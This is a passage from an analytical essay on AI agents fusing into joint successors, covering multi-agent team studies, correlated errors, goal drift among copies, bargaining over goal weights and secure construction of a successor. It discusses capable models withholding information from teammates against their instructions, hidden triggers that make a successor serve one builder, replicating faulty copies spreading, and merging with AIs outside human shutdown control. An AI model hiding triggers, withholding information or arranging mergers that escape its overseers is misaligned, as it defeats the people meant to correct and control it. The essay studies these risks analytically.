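Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. The title of the later version of their work, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, refers to this pattern. The exact threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains less than 40% of the variation in new data and the strongest language model they used was GPT-5.

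Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. A message summarizes what its sender knows, so an agent with all of the sender's information could write the same message to itself and use it as the receiver would. A single agent that has all the information and uses it perfectly can therefore always do at least as well as an agent that receives messages. But real models don't make perfect use of long or cluttered inputs, which gives teams a chance to do better. The argument also assumes that a single agent can get all the information, which isn't possible for East and West unless they send messages.

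*AgentRadio* provides the strongest evidence against a general rule that single agents are better. Its team beat the best of six solo attempts by 24 percentage points, so the team's larger budget can't explain the difference. The team also scored five points higher than one agent running Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model.

With more recent models, it also matters which part of the work the team shares. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 agents to rebuild 200 programs that they could run but whose code they could not read. Teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Nearly all the benefit came from having helpers explore what a program did before anyone wrote code. A team whose helpers did only this matched one whose helpers worked on every stage, at half the cost. Cheap models were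 useful as explorers, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than its leader alone because the leader had to fit their pieces together.

When Samway and colleagues let the agents message each other while they worked, the two stronger models did no better and the weakest scored 4 to 7 points lower. Most of the messages were progress reports to a leader that would get the results anyway.

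Coordination can be cheap when the work is well divided. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the coordinator accounted for only 1.2% to 2.3% of the total cost of running the models. In *Delegent* (2026), a strong model that passed some of its work to a much smaller one answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly, as many as it did alone, at 41% of the cost. Delegating also saved money on programming tasks, though in one set the typical task took 38 minutes instead of 25. But the most elaborate teams that Kim and colleagues tested used about six times as much text as a single agent.

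### How teams with one goal still fail

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a classification that divides team failures into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. Its own examples come from teams that forecast events. In one team, criticism from the other agents suppressed one agent's correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones forecast confidently without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

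The same lack of checking appears in a much larger study of agents that worked for different people or organizations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs, including some in which the agents' interests were fully aligned, and found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents also failed to ask for what they needed. One agent working on an antitrust case reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, but it had never contacted the agent that had it. Both failures can happen between agents that want the same thing. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an unchecked claim is usually a mistake when it comes from a partner but sometimes a strategy when it comes from an opponent. Shared values therefore protect an agent from strategic claims but not from mistaken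 ones.

Having a central agent review the work helps. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors multiplied about 17 times in teams whose members worked separately, compared with about 4 times in teams with a central reviewer. However, these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams' task failure rate was only 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

A model that can complete a task alone isn't necessarily an effective teammate, according to *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which covers 18 models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

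Some of these failures may occur because agents don't hold the goal they were given, rather than because they coordinate poorly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes an experiment in which eight models had instructions to maximize their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though they gained nothing by doing so, and small rewards for sharing made them more cooperative. A fused agent would need parts that actually share its goal, and an instruction may not be enough to produce them.

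### Failing together

Fusion also adds or increases some risks. One is that the parts of a fused agent may all make the same mistake. Suppose three inspectors each make the wrong decision 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model looking at the same data, they may always make the same errors, and the vote would then be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single inspector.

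Shared errors would also distort the fused agent's internal prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that AI buyers' mistakes needn't distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the buyers share a bias, prices may stop reflecting what people want. A fused agent could have this problem if it used the same model to estimate the value of electricity at every site.

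Correlated errors can increase the average loss by leaving no surviving factory to help rebuild, but they don't always. Suppose the East and West factories are worth 100 each, and anyone who runs a factory has a 5% chance of making a mistake that destroys it. Without rebuilding, two independent owners lose 10 of the 200 on average. A fused agent that makes the same decision for both factories has a 5% chance of losing everything, so it also loses 10 on average. If a surviving factory can help rebuild the other at a cost of 30, the average loss for independent owners falls to about 3.4. The fused agent still loses 10 because its factories are always destroyed together.

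The fused agent can recover some of this protection, because sharing a goal doesn't require sharing methods or beliefs. It could develop two forecasting systems from different data and record each system's answer before they exchange information. That might have preserved the correct minority view in the forecasting team. The agent would need a second system, though, and would have to resolve some disagreements between the two.

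The successor's own goal is harder to back up. In the first section's example, each side got 85 by trading and 90 by fusing. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the successor turns out to have the wrong goal, or that an attacker takes control of it, and that both sides then get nothing. Fusing is better on average only if

90(1 − *q*) > 85, which means *q* < 1/18, or about 5.6%.

Spare copies would protect the successor from a fire, but they would all have the same flawed goal. A trader whose partner goes wrong still has its own assets, unless the partner is strong enough to take them.

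### When the parts drift apart

Even if the successor has the right goal at first, its parts may not keep it. The single check Dai proposed is enough only if the goal stays fixed. A fused agent might run thousands of copies that learn from their work at different sites, and this learning can change their goals as well as their skills. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites an experiment in which a language model trained to put security flaws into code also began to recommend hiring an assassin to deal with a difficult spouse.

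Copying makes drift more dangerous, because some changes help a part spread. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome of the model, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and people consume nothing.

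Ely and Szentes studied a market, but copies inside a single agent could spread in a similar way. Suppose one copy in a million is faulty and produces three copies of itself per generation, while sound copies produce two. The faulty copies become 1.5 times as common relative to sound ones each generation, and they catch up after about 34 generations. Their share shrinks instead if inspectors delete more than a third of them in every generation, so inspections can miss some faulty copies but have to continue.

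The agent could also regularly restart its parts from a verified original. That would remove any drift, but it would erase whatever the parts had learned about their sites, and this local knowledge was the reason to let them make decisions. The agent could save simple facts in a file and give them to the new copies. Skills would be harder to save, since a neural network may store them in the same connections that shape its goals.

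A fused agent that must keep inspecting its own parts loses some of its advantage over traders who inspect each other. The two disarmed agents in the earlier example spent 3% of their joint income a year on inspections, equivalent to a single payment of 60% of one year's income. If the fused agent spends 1% a year inspecting its parts, fusing saves the equivalent of a single payment of 40% of one year's income. If it has to spend 3%, fusing saves nothing on inspections.

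## Fusing only in part

Two agents can fuse only in part. One can care somewhat about what the other wants while keeping its own assets and goal. The two can also build a joint successor to run one mine or one power line and keep everything else separate. Partial fusion sometimes captures nearly all the gain from full fusion, and both agents keep most of what they own if something goes wrong.

### A small weight on the other's payoff

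In the earlier investment example, A could spend 40 on adapting to B, which would raise their joint surplus by 70. With an equal split, adapting leaves A 5 worse off and B 35 better off, so a selfish A doesn't do it. Now let A give B's payoff a weight of θ, so that A maximizes its own payoff plus θ times B's. A adapts if

35θ > 5, which means θ > 1/7, or about 0.14.

B makes its own improvement anyway, so the total reaches 80, as much as a fused agent would achieve. If A instead owned the assets and took 80% of the surplus, B would not make its improvement if it cared only about its own payoff, because the improvement would cost B 10 and bring 6 to B and 24 to A. To make it, B would need to give A's gain a weight above 1/6.

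At θ = 1, each agent counts both payoffs equally, as a fused agent with equal weights does. The last part of the way to 1 adds little. Suppose two agents face many possible investments that each cost 1 and bring a joint gain of between 1 and 2, with every gain in that range equally likely. They split each gain equally, so selfish agents make none of these investments. Agents with weight θ make the ones that bring more than 2/(1 + θ), and the share of the possible benefit they still miss is

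((1 − θ)/(1 + θ))².

That is 56% at θ = 1/7, 25% at θ = 1/3 and only 11% at θ = 1/2, because the investments they still skip are barely worth making.

Agents can get the benefits of trade without an agreement if each gives enough weight to the other's goal. Suppose Clip's factory can make 40 paperclips or 100 staples, and Staple's can make 100 paperclips or 40 staples. Clip will make staples if it values a staple at more than 0.4 paperclips. If Staple values paperclips as much, it will make paperclips, and each agent will get 100 of what it wants. But if only Clip gives weight to the other's goal, both factories will make staples, leaving Staple with 140 staples and Clip with no paperclips.

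The agents who shared food to protect each other against bad luck would also need fewer promises if each gave some weight to the other's utility. With a weight of 0.5, the lucky agent would give away 0.8 of its 4 units unprompted, because the first bites matter so much to a partner with nothing. That alone would achieve 82% of the possible gain, however impatient the two are, compared with 47% for selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.2.

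Agents in larger groups may need to give away much more of their rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures how much of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep up to 75% and give the other player the remaining 25%, which is equivalent to θ = 1/3. Now suppose each of *n* agents can spend 1 on a project that returns 2, split equally among them. By a formula in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), they contribute only if each keeps less than 2/*n* of its rewards. Ten agents would each have to give away more than 80%, and a hundred agents more than 98%. Both cases are still short of full fusion, because an agent needs to care only a little less than half as much about each of the others as about itself.

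A and B can't contract to exchange rewards, because no enforcer could measure the rewards. A weight in A's own goal doesn't need an enforcer, because A acts on what it can see for itself.

### When the split changes too

So far, the split of the surplus has not depended on what the agents care about. Dur and Tichem (2012), in *Social Relations and Relational Incentives*, studied a manager and an employee who may like or dislike each other and who bargain over pay. In the simplest case, where both have equal bargaining power, the manager and employee choose the pay that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. The more altruistic side gets a smaller share of the surplus because it also values its partner's gains.

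Suppose A and B bargain by this rule after investing, and get nothing if the talks fail. If only A cares about the other, its share of the surplus shrinks just enough to cancel the value it places on B's gain. With a weight of 1/4 on B's gain, A gets a third of the surplus instead of half and still doesn't adapt. It adapts only once its weight is above 4/7, and by then B takes the entire surplus. If only B cares, a weight just above 1/8 is enough to make A adapt, because B then lets A have more than 4/7 of the surplus. If they care equally, the split stays equal and the threshold is again 1/7. A one-sided weight therefore works much better in B, the agent that would otherwise hold up the other.

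Caring also affects agreements that depend on threats. Dur and Tichem find that altruism makes a promised bonus more credible but a threat of dismissal less so. Suppose an employee who shirks produces 50, and he and his manager could each get 30 elsewhere. A selfish manager dismisses him, because the two would get 60 in total apart and only 50 together. A manager who gives the wage she pays him a weight of 0.5 would rather keep him at a wage of 32, which is worth 18 + 16 = 34 to her, than leave for 30. He knows this, so he shirks. Worse relations can therefore increase effort, and sometimes leave the two better off. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) similarly argues that altruists are easy to exploit and reluctant to punish betrayal.

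However, Dur and Tichem assume that the caring ends when the manager and employee part. If the manager still gave a weight of 0.5 to whatever the employee earned elsewhere, dismissing him would be worth 30 + 15 = 45 to her, and her threat to do so would be credible again. It may be better to assume that the weight persists when it is built into an AI's goal.

Partial weights do much less to prevent wars caused by shifting power. In the two-pie example, war came because A would be strong enough tomorrow to offer B only 0.18 of the pie. With any weight below 1, A still prefers each slice for itself, so caring about B doesn't change A's offer. B would stay peaceful if its own weight were above 4/9, but A would take advantage of this and offer even less. B would end up with at most 1.1 pies, when it could have expected 1.26 from fighting, so a selfish B would not agree to take on such a weight.

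The evidence from people is mixed. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005) used a company's personnel records to study workers whose effort hurt their colleagues under a relative pay scheme. The workers took some account of this harm, especially when they worked beside friends, but only when they could monitor one another. That looks more like a self-enforcing agreement than workers placing real weight on each other's payoffs. *Does Group Identity Prevent Inefficient Investment in Outside Option?* (2024) reports that a shared group identity didn't stop people from spending money to strengthen their bargaining position, although it had reduced hold-up in an earlier experiment by the same researchers.

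### Pooling one task

Two firms can also set up a joint venture, a company they own together to run a single activity. Agents could similarly build a successor with authority over one domain, such as the ships that run between their factories. The successor has a single goal within that domain, so nobody has to bargain over its decisions there. But the problems of trading by contract return wherever the domain meets the rest of the agents' operations.

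Suppose A employs an engineer who would add 70 to the venture but is worth 40 at home. A owns half the venture, so it would gain only 35 by sending her, and it keeps her at home. Pooling the ships has ended the haggling over them, but each owner still decides what else to contribute.

The successor's goal also needs a limit on which effects it counts. Suppose one timetable earns the shipping line 100, and another earns it 90 but saves A's factory 30. A fully fused agent would choose the second. A successor that counts only shipping profits chooses the first, and the owners lose 20 between them. If they tell it to count effects on their factories too, it has to rely on A's report of the saving. If the true saving were 8, A would still gain 3 by reporting 30, because it bears only half of the 10 that the shipping line loses. The two owners together would lose 2.

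The venture can also affect the owners' other dealings. B may learn A's costs from the shipping records and use them in a negotiation about something else. If either owner can dissolve the venture, the one who would keep the ships can threaten to do so. Pooling therefore works best when the task has few effects on the rest of each owner's business and both owners can check the contributions it needs, so it suits a power line better than a research laboratory.

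For heavily armed agents, the most valuable thing to pool may be their weapons. Two agents in an earlier example spent 12% of their income guarding against each other. Suppose a joint successor held all the weapons and protected both agents at a cost of 2%. The agents would still have to inspect each other's factories for secret arms production, at a cost of perhaps 3%. They would save 7% and keep separate goals. But a successor with all the weapons could take everything else too. The agents would have to check its goal as carefully as a full successor's, so partial fusion would hardly reduce the cost of verification.

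### Choosing goals for their effect on others

An agent may also change its goal, or appoint a delegate with a different one, because of how others will respond. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* counts such changes as commitments.

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price is 12 minus their total output. Each hires a manager who maximizes the firm's own profit plus some weight times the other firm's profit, and each manager knows what the other wants.

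| Weight of A's manager on B's profit | Weight of B's manager on A's profit | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 11.5 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| −1 | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A loses if it alone hires a kind manager, because B's manager sees A's output fall and produces more. A gains by hiring a spiteful manager, who makes 6 units whatever happens, because B's manager then cuts output from 4 units to 3. If both owners hire spiteful managers, the price falls to zero, but if both hire kind ones, both owners gain at their customers' expense.

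Spite helps A only if B knows about it. If B's manager didn't know and still made 4 units, A's spiteful manager would earn only 12, less than a selfish one would. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved a more hopeful result in *Observable Contracts*. If everyone knows the contracts that the players sign with their delegates, any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another can become the game's only equilibrium without empty threats. The players still have to settle which of these outcomes they want.

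An agent can gain by caring about another even when the other doesn't care back. In *Human Relations in the Workplace*, Rotemberg (1994) argues that altruism can be individually rational for some workers, for example when two people share the income from joint work and each one's effort makes the other's more productive. A worker who cares about a colleague then tries harder, which encourages the colleague to try harder too. In the market example, by contrast, B responds to A's restraint by taking more, so caring about B costs A money.

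For a similar reason, owners can benefit from choosing a leader who empathizes with employees. *Leadership Style and Incentives* concludes that shareholders gain from appointing such a leader when the firm could exploit many new ideas, but not when new ideas are scarce. It is hard to write a contract that rewards an idea nobody has had yet, so the leader's empathy has to convince employees that they will be rewarded.

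Some changes of goal have nothing to do with what the partner wants. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggested giving an agent an extra, otherwise meaningless goal for others to threaten. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI gives up a market. Bob could make the AI care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob would suffer no harm if the AI refused.

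The AI has to care equally about both threats, and Alice has to believe that it does. If it cared less about burned money, she would go back to threatening the business. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is, which makes it harder to match them. Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on 101 scenarios. Describing the surrogate goal in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step method in which a model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so newer models may do better.

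Safe Pareto improvements can make clashes less harmful without changing either side's goals. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider two players who each get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. By committing to other moves and side payments, the players can shift each payoff halfway towards 5. Two darers then get −2 each, and a player who swerves alone gets 3. The incentives keep the same pattern, so the players can expect to act as they would have before. Both can accept the new game even if they disagree about who would have won the old one.

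### When partial fusion lasts

Mutual weights are fragile if either side can drop them. In the market example, two owners with kind managers earn 17.6 each. If A secretly switched to a selfish manager, it would earn 18.4. If A switched openly and B kept its kind manager, A would earn 23. B's weight is therefore safe only if it depends on A's, so that if either owner switches to a selfish manager, the other does too and both fall back to 16.

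Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found a similar pattern in a model where more successful preferences spread through a population. If agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, it must be an ordinary equilibrium of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means both defect. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2025) found that when agents can choose their partners, preferences for efficient outcomes and for partners of one's own kind can be stable together. These results may not carry over to agents with more flexible strategies. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, object that such models usually assume agents always play an equilibrium given their own preferences.

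The temptation to drop a weight secretly comes mainly from whoever still has the original goal, such as the owner who hired a manager. A manager who really cares about B has no reason to secretly stop caring, because it would then make choices that are worse by its current goal. A weight is therefore less reliable in an AI that its owner can retrain at any time than in an AI that controls its own goals, unless the partner can inspect each new version.

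A joint venture is more likely to grow into full fusion, because each leak gives the partners a reason to pool more. If A won't send its engineer, they can pool their engineers. If the timetable doesn't account for the factories, they can pool the factories. They stop when the remaining leaks cost less than the next extension would. But each step may change what each partner could do alone. If A can still run its business without the venture and B can't, A can demand better terms for the next step. If B sees this coming, it may refuse the first step or insist on settling everything at once.

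Agents that put weight on each other's payoffs have less reason to fuse fully. In the investment example, raising A's weight above 1/7 adds nothing to the total. Even with a wide range of investments, a weight of one half captures 89% of the benefit. The main remaining reason to fuse fully would be the resources needed to keep inspecting two minds.

An agent with many partners has another reason to fuse only in part. People give some weight to the interests of relatives, friends and colleagues at the same time, and can add a new friend without renegotiating with the others. But if an agent hands everything to a successor built with one partner, it has nothing left to offer a second, who would have to bargain with the successor instead.

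## Agreeing the terms of a fusion and carrying it out

An agent that fuses completely has to give everything it owns to a successor and then shut itself down. Two agents could do this in six steps: establish what each would get without a deal, disclose their goals, agree how much weight each one's goals will get, build the successor while both watch, hand over their assets, and shut down. The main danger is bluffing in the early steps, when either agent can still walk away, and theft in the later ones.

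### Establishing the fallbacks

Agreeing the terms of a fusion starts with each agent's fallback, which is what it would get without fusing, because neither will accept less. The fallback is what each gets from trading if they already trade, or what each expects to get from fighting if they are close to war.

Fallbacks also affect how the two divide the gain. The Nash bargaining solution, the rule that set the employee's pay in an earlier example, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), which applies this rule to neural networks, notes that players can strengthen their bargaining position by improving their fallbacks. Suppose A and B are dividing one pie, and each could get 0.3 by fighting. The rule gives each of them 0.5. If A spends 0.04 on weapons that raise its own fallback to 0.4 and lower B's to 0.2, the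 rule gives A 0.6, a net gain of 0.06. If B then does the same, they are back to equal shares and have wasted 0.08 between them.

An agent that is trying to get better terms by growing stronger will keep arming during the talks or keep finding reasons to postpone them. The two agents can remove this incentive by basing the terms on each side's strength at a date before the talks began, provided they can still establish what that strength was.

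Some strengths are hard to prove. A may have a secret weapon that stops working once B knows about it. B could commit in advance to counting the weapon at its full value if A reveals it, but even hearing that A has a secret would prompt B to start looking for it. A weak agent may also put up dummy missiles to look stronger. The two could build a program that inspects both sides, reports only the likely outcome of a war, and then deletes itself. But building a program that both sides trust with all their secrets would take much of the work needed to build the successor.

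### Disclosing goals

An agent can easily lie about the scale of its utilities. If Clip reports triple its true utilities and the two agents agree on equal weights, the successor behaves as though the weight on paperclips were 0.75. This weight is above the threshold of about 0.71 in the factory example, so the successor makes 140 paperclips and no staples. The agents can prevent this by first converting both utility functions to a common range, or by using Nash's rule, which gives the same outcome whatever the scale.

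An agent can gain under Nash's rule by lying about its attitude to risk. Suppose A's utility is the square root of its share of a pie, so that A dislikes gambling, while B's utility is proportional to its share. The rule gives A the share *x* that maximizes √*x* × (1 − *x*), which is one third. If A pretends to have the same utility function as B, it gets half.

Such lies don't necessarily waste anything. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two agents who divide several goods and can both misstate their utilities. Under a class of rules that includes Nash's, both can lie and still reach a division that they could have reached by trading at market prices with equal budgets.

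But Sobel's agents take their goods home and use them as they like, whereas a fused agent acts on the goals it was told about. Suppose A lies and gets half the pie, and the successor can bet A's half on a coin toss that pays either 1.1 pies or nothing. The bet is good for the goal A described, so the successor takes it. A's true utility then averages 0.52, whereas honesty would have given it a third of the pie, with a utility of 0.58. Lying about a goal is therefore riskier in a fusion than in an ordinary negotiation. This risk doesn't apply to lies about a fallback, because the successor has no further use for that number.

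The best check on a stated goal is the agent's past conduct. If Clip claims to care deeply about a mountain but has never spent anything to protect it, Staple should suspect that Clip plans to "give up" the mountain in return for more weight on paperclips.

Honest statements can mislead too. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), player A is cautious and judges each move by the worst that could follow. Player B truthfully reveals what it would do after one of those moves. This makes the move look safer, so A chooses it, and B's payoff rises from 2 to 3. Because an agent can choose which truths to tell, agents planning to fuse should agree in advance on what each must disclose. The fullest disclosure would be an agent's whole code, but *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that schemes requiring this may be impractical.

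### When neither side can check the other's fallback

If the fallbacks stay private, some worthwhile fusions will fail however the two bargain. This follows from a theorem in Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). The theorem concerns a seller who owns an object that a buyer wants. Each knows only their own value for it, the two ranges of possible values overlap, and either can refuse to take part. Without an outside subsidy, no bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more.

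The theorem applies to fusion if we treat one agent as a seller and the other as a buyer. Suppose A and B would have a total value of 1 to share if they fused. If they don't fuse, A gets *a* and B gets *b*, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Fusing is worthwhile if *a* + *b* is less than 1. A is like a seller who gives up *a* in return for a share of the total, and B is like a buyer who would give A at most 1 − *b*.

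For a buyer and seller with these odds, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that under the best possible procedure, the two trade only if the gain is at least 1/4. A and B would therefore fuse only if fusing brought them at least a quarter of a pie more than their fallbacks. They can achieve this much with a simple procedure. Each names the share it wants, they fuse if the two demands fit into one pie, and they split anything left over equally. In equilibrium, each agent demands

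1/4 + 2/3 × (its own fallback).

If both agents have fallbacks worth 0.4, each demands about 0.52. The demands add up to more than the fusion's total value of 1, so the agents don't fuse and lose a joint gain of 0.2. On average, agents miss 44% of the worthwhile fusions, but these are the least valuable ones, so they still get 84% of the possible gain.

To make the two sides fuse whenever it is worthwhile, an outsider would have to pay them an average subsidy of 1/6 of a pie, which equals the entire average gain from fusing. Each side tells the truth only if it expects to receive the whole gain itself, so together they must receive twice what fusing produces.

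The two agents can do almost as well by simply offering each other equal shares. They then fuse whenever both fallbacks are below 0.5, and they get 75% of the possible gain without reporting anything. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that a fixed price can always achieve at least half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

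The failure also depends on doubt about whether fusing is worthwhile. If both agents know that neither fallback can be more than half a pie, both will always accept equal shares. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* shows similarly that partners with private valuations can divide a jointly owned asset efficiently as long as nobody owns too large a share.

Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, found that two agents can sometimes trade efficiently despite private information if each owns one of two assets that work much better together, because each would pay more to complete the pair than the other needs for giving up its half. If one agent owns both assets, an efficient sale is impossible. According to Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, agents who dislike risk enough can also trade efficiently, but this wouldn't help Clip,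 which doesn't mind risk in paperclips.

Two agents who trade many times can also link a large number of independent decisions, a remedy from earlier work that Figueroa and Skreta cite. Suppose both sides know that A's costs are high in about half of all deals. Over 100 deals, they can let A claim high costs only 50 times, so A does best to save those claims for deals where they are true. A fusion happens only once, so A's single claim about its fallback can't be checked against an average. More rounds of talks don't solve the problem, since the theorem covers procedures with any number of rounds. Proof of the fallbacks would solve it, so the inspection program could be worth building despite the work involved.

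### Settling the weights

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave the classic argument that a choice on behalf of several people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that the weights have to shift over time if the people's beliefs differ. Harsanyi's argument doesn't determine which weights two agents should choose, and sometimes no weights will satisfy both.

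Dai's paperclip and staple AIs each need at least 60% of the universe, so only one can succeed. Suppose a successor could reach the paperclip target with probability 0.9 or the staple target with probability 0.8, and that a war would give each AI a 0.3 chance of reaching its own target. If the successor gives paperclips a weight of *w* and staples a weight of 1 − *w*, it pursues paperclips whenever 0.9*w* is greater than 0.8(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 8/17 (about 0.47).

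| Arrangement | Paperclip AI's chance | Staple AI's chance |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weight on paperclips above 0.47 (including equal weights) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Weight on paperclips below 0.47 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Fair coin decides which AI gets all the weight | 0.45 | 0.40 |

If the weight is above or below 0.47, one of the AIs refuses to fuse. Both accept a fair coin flip, because each expects more from it than from war.

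The coin doesn't have to be fair. Dai wrote that the AI with the poorer prospects should agree only if fusing gives it close to a 50% chance of success, but it needs only to match its chance without fusing. Here that is each AI's 0.3 chance of success in a war. The paperclip AI therefore needs to win the toss at least 1/3 of the time, because 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and the staple AI at least 3/8 of the time. These minimums add up to about 0.71, which leaves room to bargain. Under Nash's rule, the paperclip AI would win about 48% of the time. If war were less destructive and gave each AI a 0.45 chance, the minimums would be 1/2 and 9/16, which add up to more than 1, so no lottery would satisfy both.

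### When to toss the coin

The two agents can't leave the toss to their successor, because with equal weights it would skip the toss and make paperclips. If they forced it to toss but let it reconsider afterwards, it would ignore the result whenever staples won. A weight of exactly 8/17 on paperclips would make it indifferent, but if it then learned that its chance of success with staples was 0.81 rather than 0.80, it would choose staples without a toss.

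The toss therefore has to determine which weights the builders install. People change their minds about lotteries too. In an experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018), people most often chose the option that was fair beforehand, then switched to the one that was fair afterwards.

The original agents have the same temptation. If the staple AI loses the toss and still has its weapons, it can expect 0.3 from a war and nothing from the deal, so it fights. The toss must therefore come after both agents have given up the means to fight but before the successor has a goal to act on. The agents could first hand their assets to a simple program that can only guard them and start the successor, then toss the coin and have the program start the successor with the winning weights.

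Neither side should control the coin toss. Each can choose a secret number, send the other an encrypted copy, and reveal the number only after both copies have arrived. If the sum is even, the paperclip side wins. Whoever reveals last will know the result first and may refuse to reveal their own number, so a refusal has to count as a loss.

A lottery can also make one AI lose unnecessarily, because the conflict it resolves may not be real. Suppose the paperclip AI needs only 40% of the universe but says 60%, to leave a safety margin. If it told the truth, a successor could try to make 40% paperclips and 60% staples, and both AIs might reach their targets. Because it overstates its needs, the targets look incompatible, and it enters a lottery that it will lose about half the time.

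### Building the successor

The next step is the secure joint construction that Dai described. Even with both agents watching, either could hide a trigger, such as a few lines of code that make the successor serve only that agent after some signal. For ordinary software, each can compile the agreed code on its own machines and compare the results byte by byte. A trained network is harder to check. The agents could fix the training data, its order and every random number, and then repeat the training separately. Matching results would show that nobody had interfered with the run, but not what goals the network had learned. Each agent should be suspicious if the other insists on supplying the data or the hardware itself.

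If two agents are the only great powers left, they have no trusted outsider to host the work or settle disputes. Dai raised this problem for minds that rewrite their own goals instead of building a successor, and thought it might stop groups of them from combining completely. The problem is less serious when the two agents build a successor together, because each can check the work itself, but they still need a site that neither can seize.

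In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post, Dai pointed out that if humans can shut down or change an AI and its successors, that AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't under the same kind of control. The second AI would give its assets to a successor that the first AI's overseers could redirect. The two groups of overseers could agree to share control of the successor, but then they would have to be parties to the deal.

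### Goals that nobody can read

Each agent discussed so far has had a goal it could write down. Current AIs are neural networks, and whatever goals they have may be spread across billions of learned numbers. The 2023 post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that, in that case, merging utility functions is hardly more plausible for AIs than for people. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

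Dai had answered an earlier version of this objection in 2019, suggesting that AIs might not need to formalize their goals if they could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes. A successor could then maximize a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. Dai accepted that the two AIs would probably still have to look inside the networks to bargain over the weights. If an AI's goals were too entangled with the rest of its mind to isolate, Dai expected it to lose out to AIs that were nearly as intelligent and had separable goals, because those could merge.

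That last argument is about which AIs would win in the long run, so it doesn't help two entangled AIs that want to fuse today. It also depends on an AI losing little ability by having a separable goal, which is hard to know in advance.

Dai has a stronger reply to the 2023 post, which is that AIs without utility functions can still negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise. This is right, since people write constitutions without reading each other's brains, but the two AIs still need to know that the compromise they specify matches what each of them wants. An agent that can't read its own goal can usually still say which of two outcomes it prefers. The two could therefore train a scoring program for each agent on thousands of these judgments, and give the successor a weighted sum of the scores as its goal.

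The scores would probably be accurate for cases like those in the training set. However, a powerful successor will search for plans with unusually high scores, and some plans will score high only because the program overrates them. If the program badly overrates one plan in a thousand and the successor considers 10,000 plans, about ten will be badly overrated, and any of them could get the top score. An agent whose goal is hard to read therefore takes a greater risk by fusing than Clip does, even if its partner is honest.

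Another approach combines the networks' outputs. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a network's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the network gives it. Taking a weighted average of two networks' utilities then corresponds to raising each network's probability for an outcome to the power of its weight, multiplying the two, and rescaling the results across outcomes to add up to 1.

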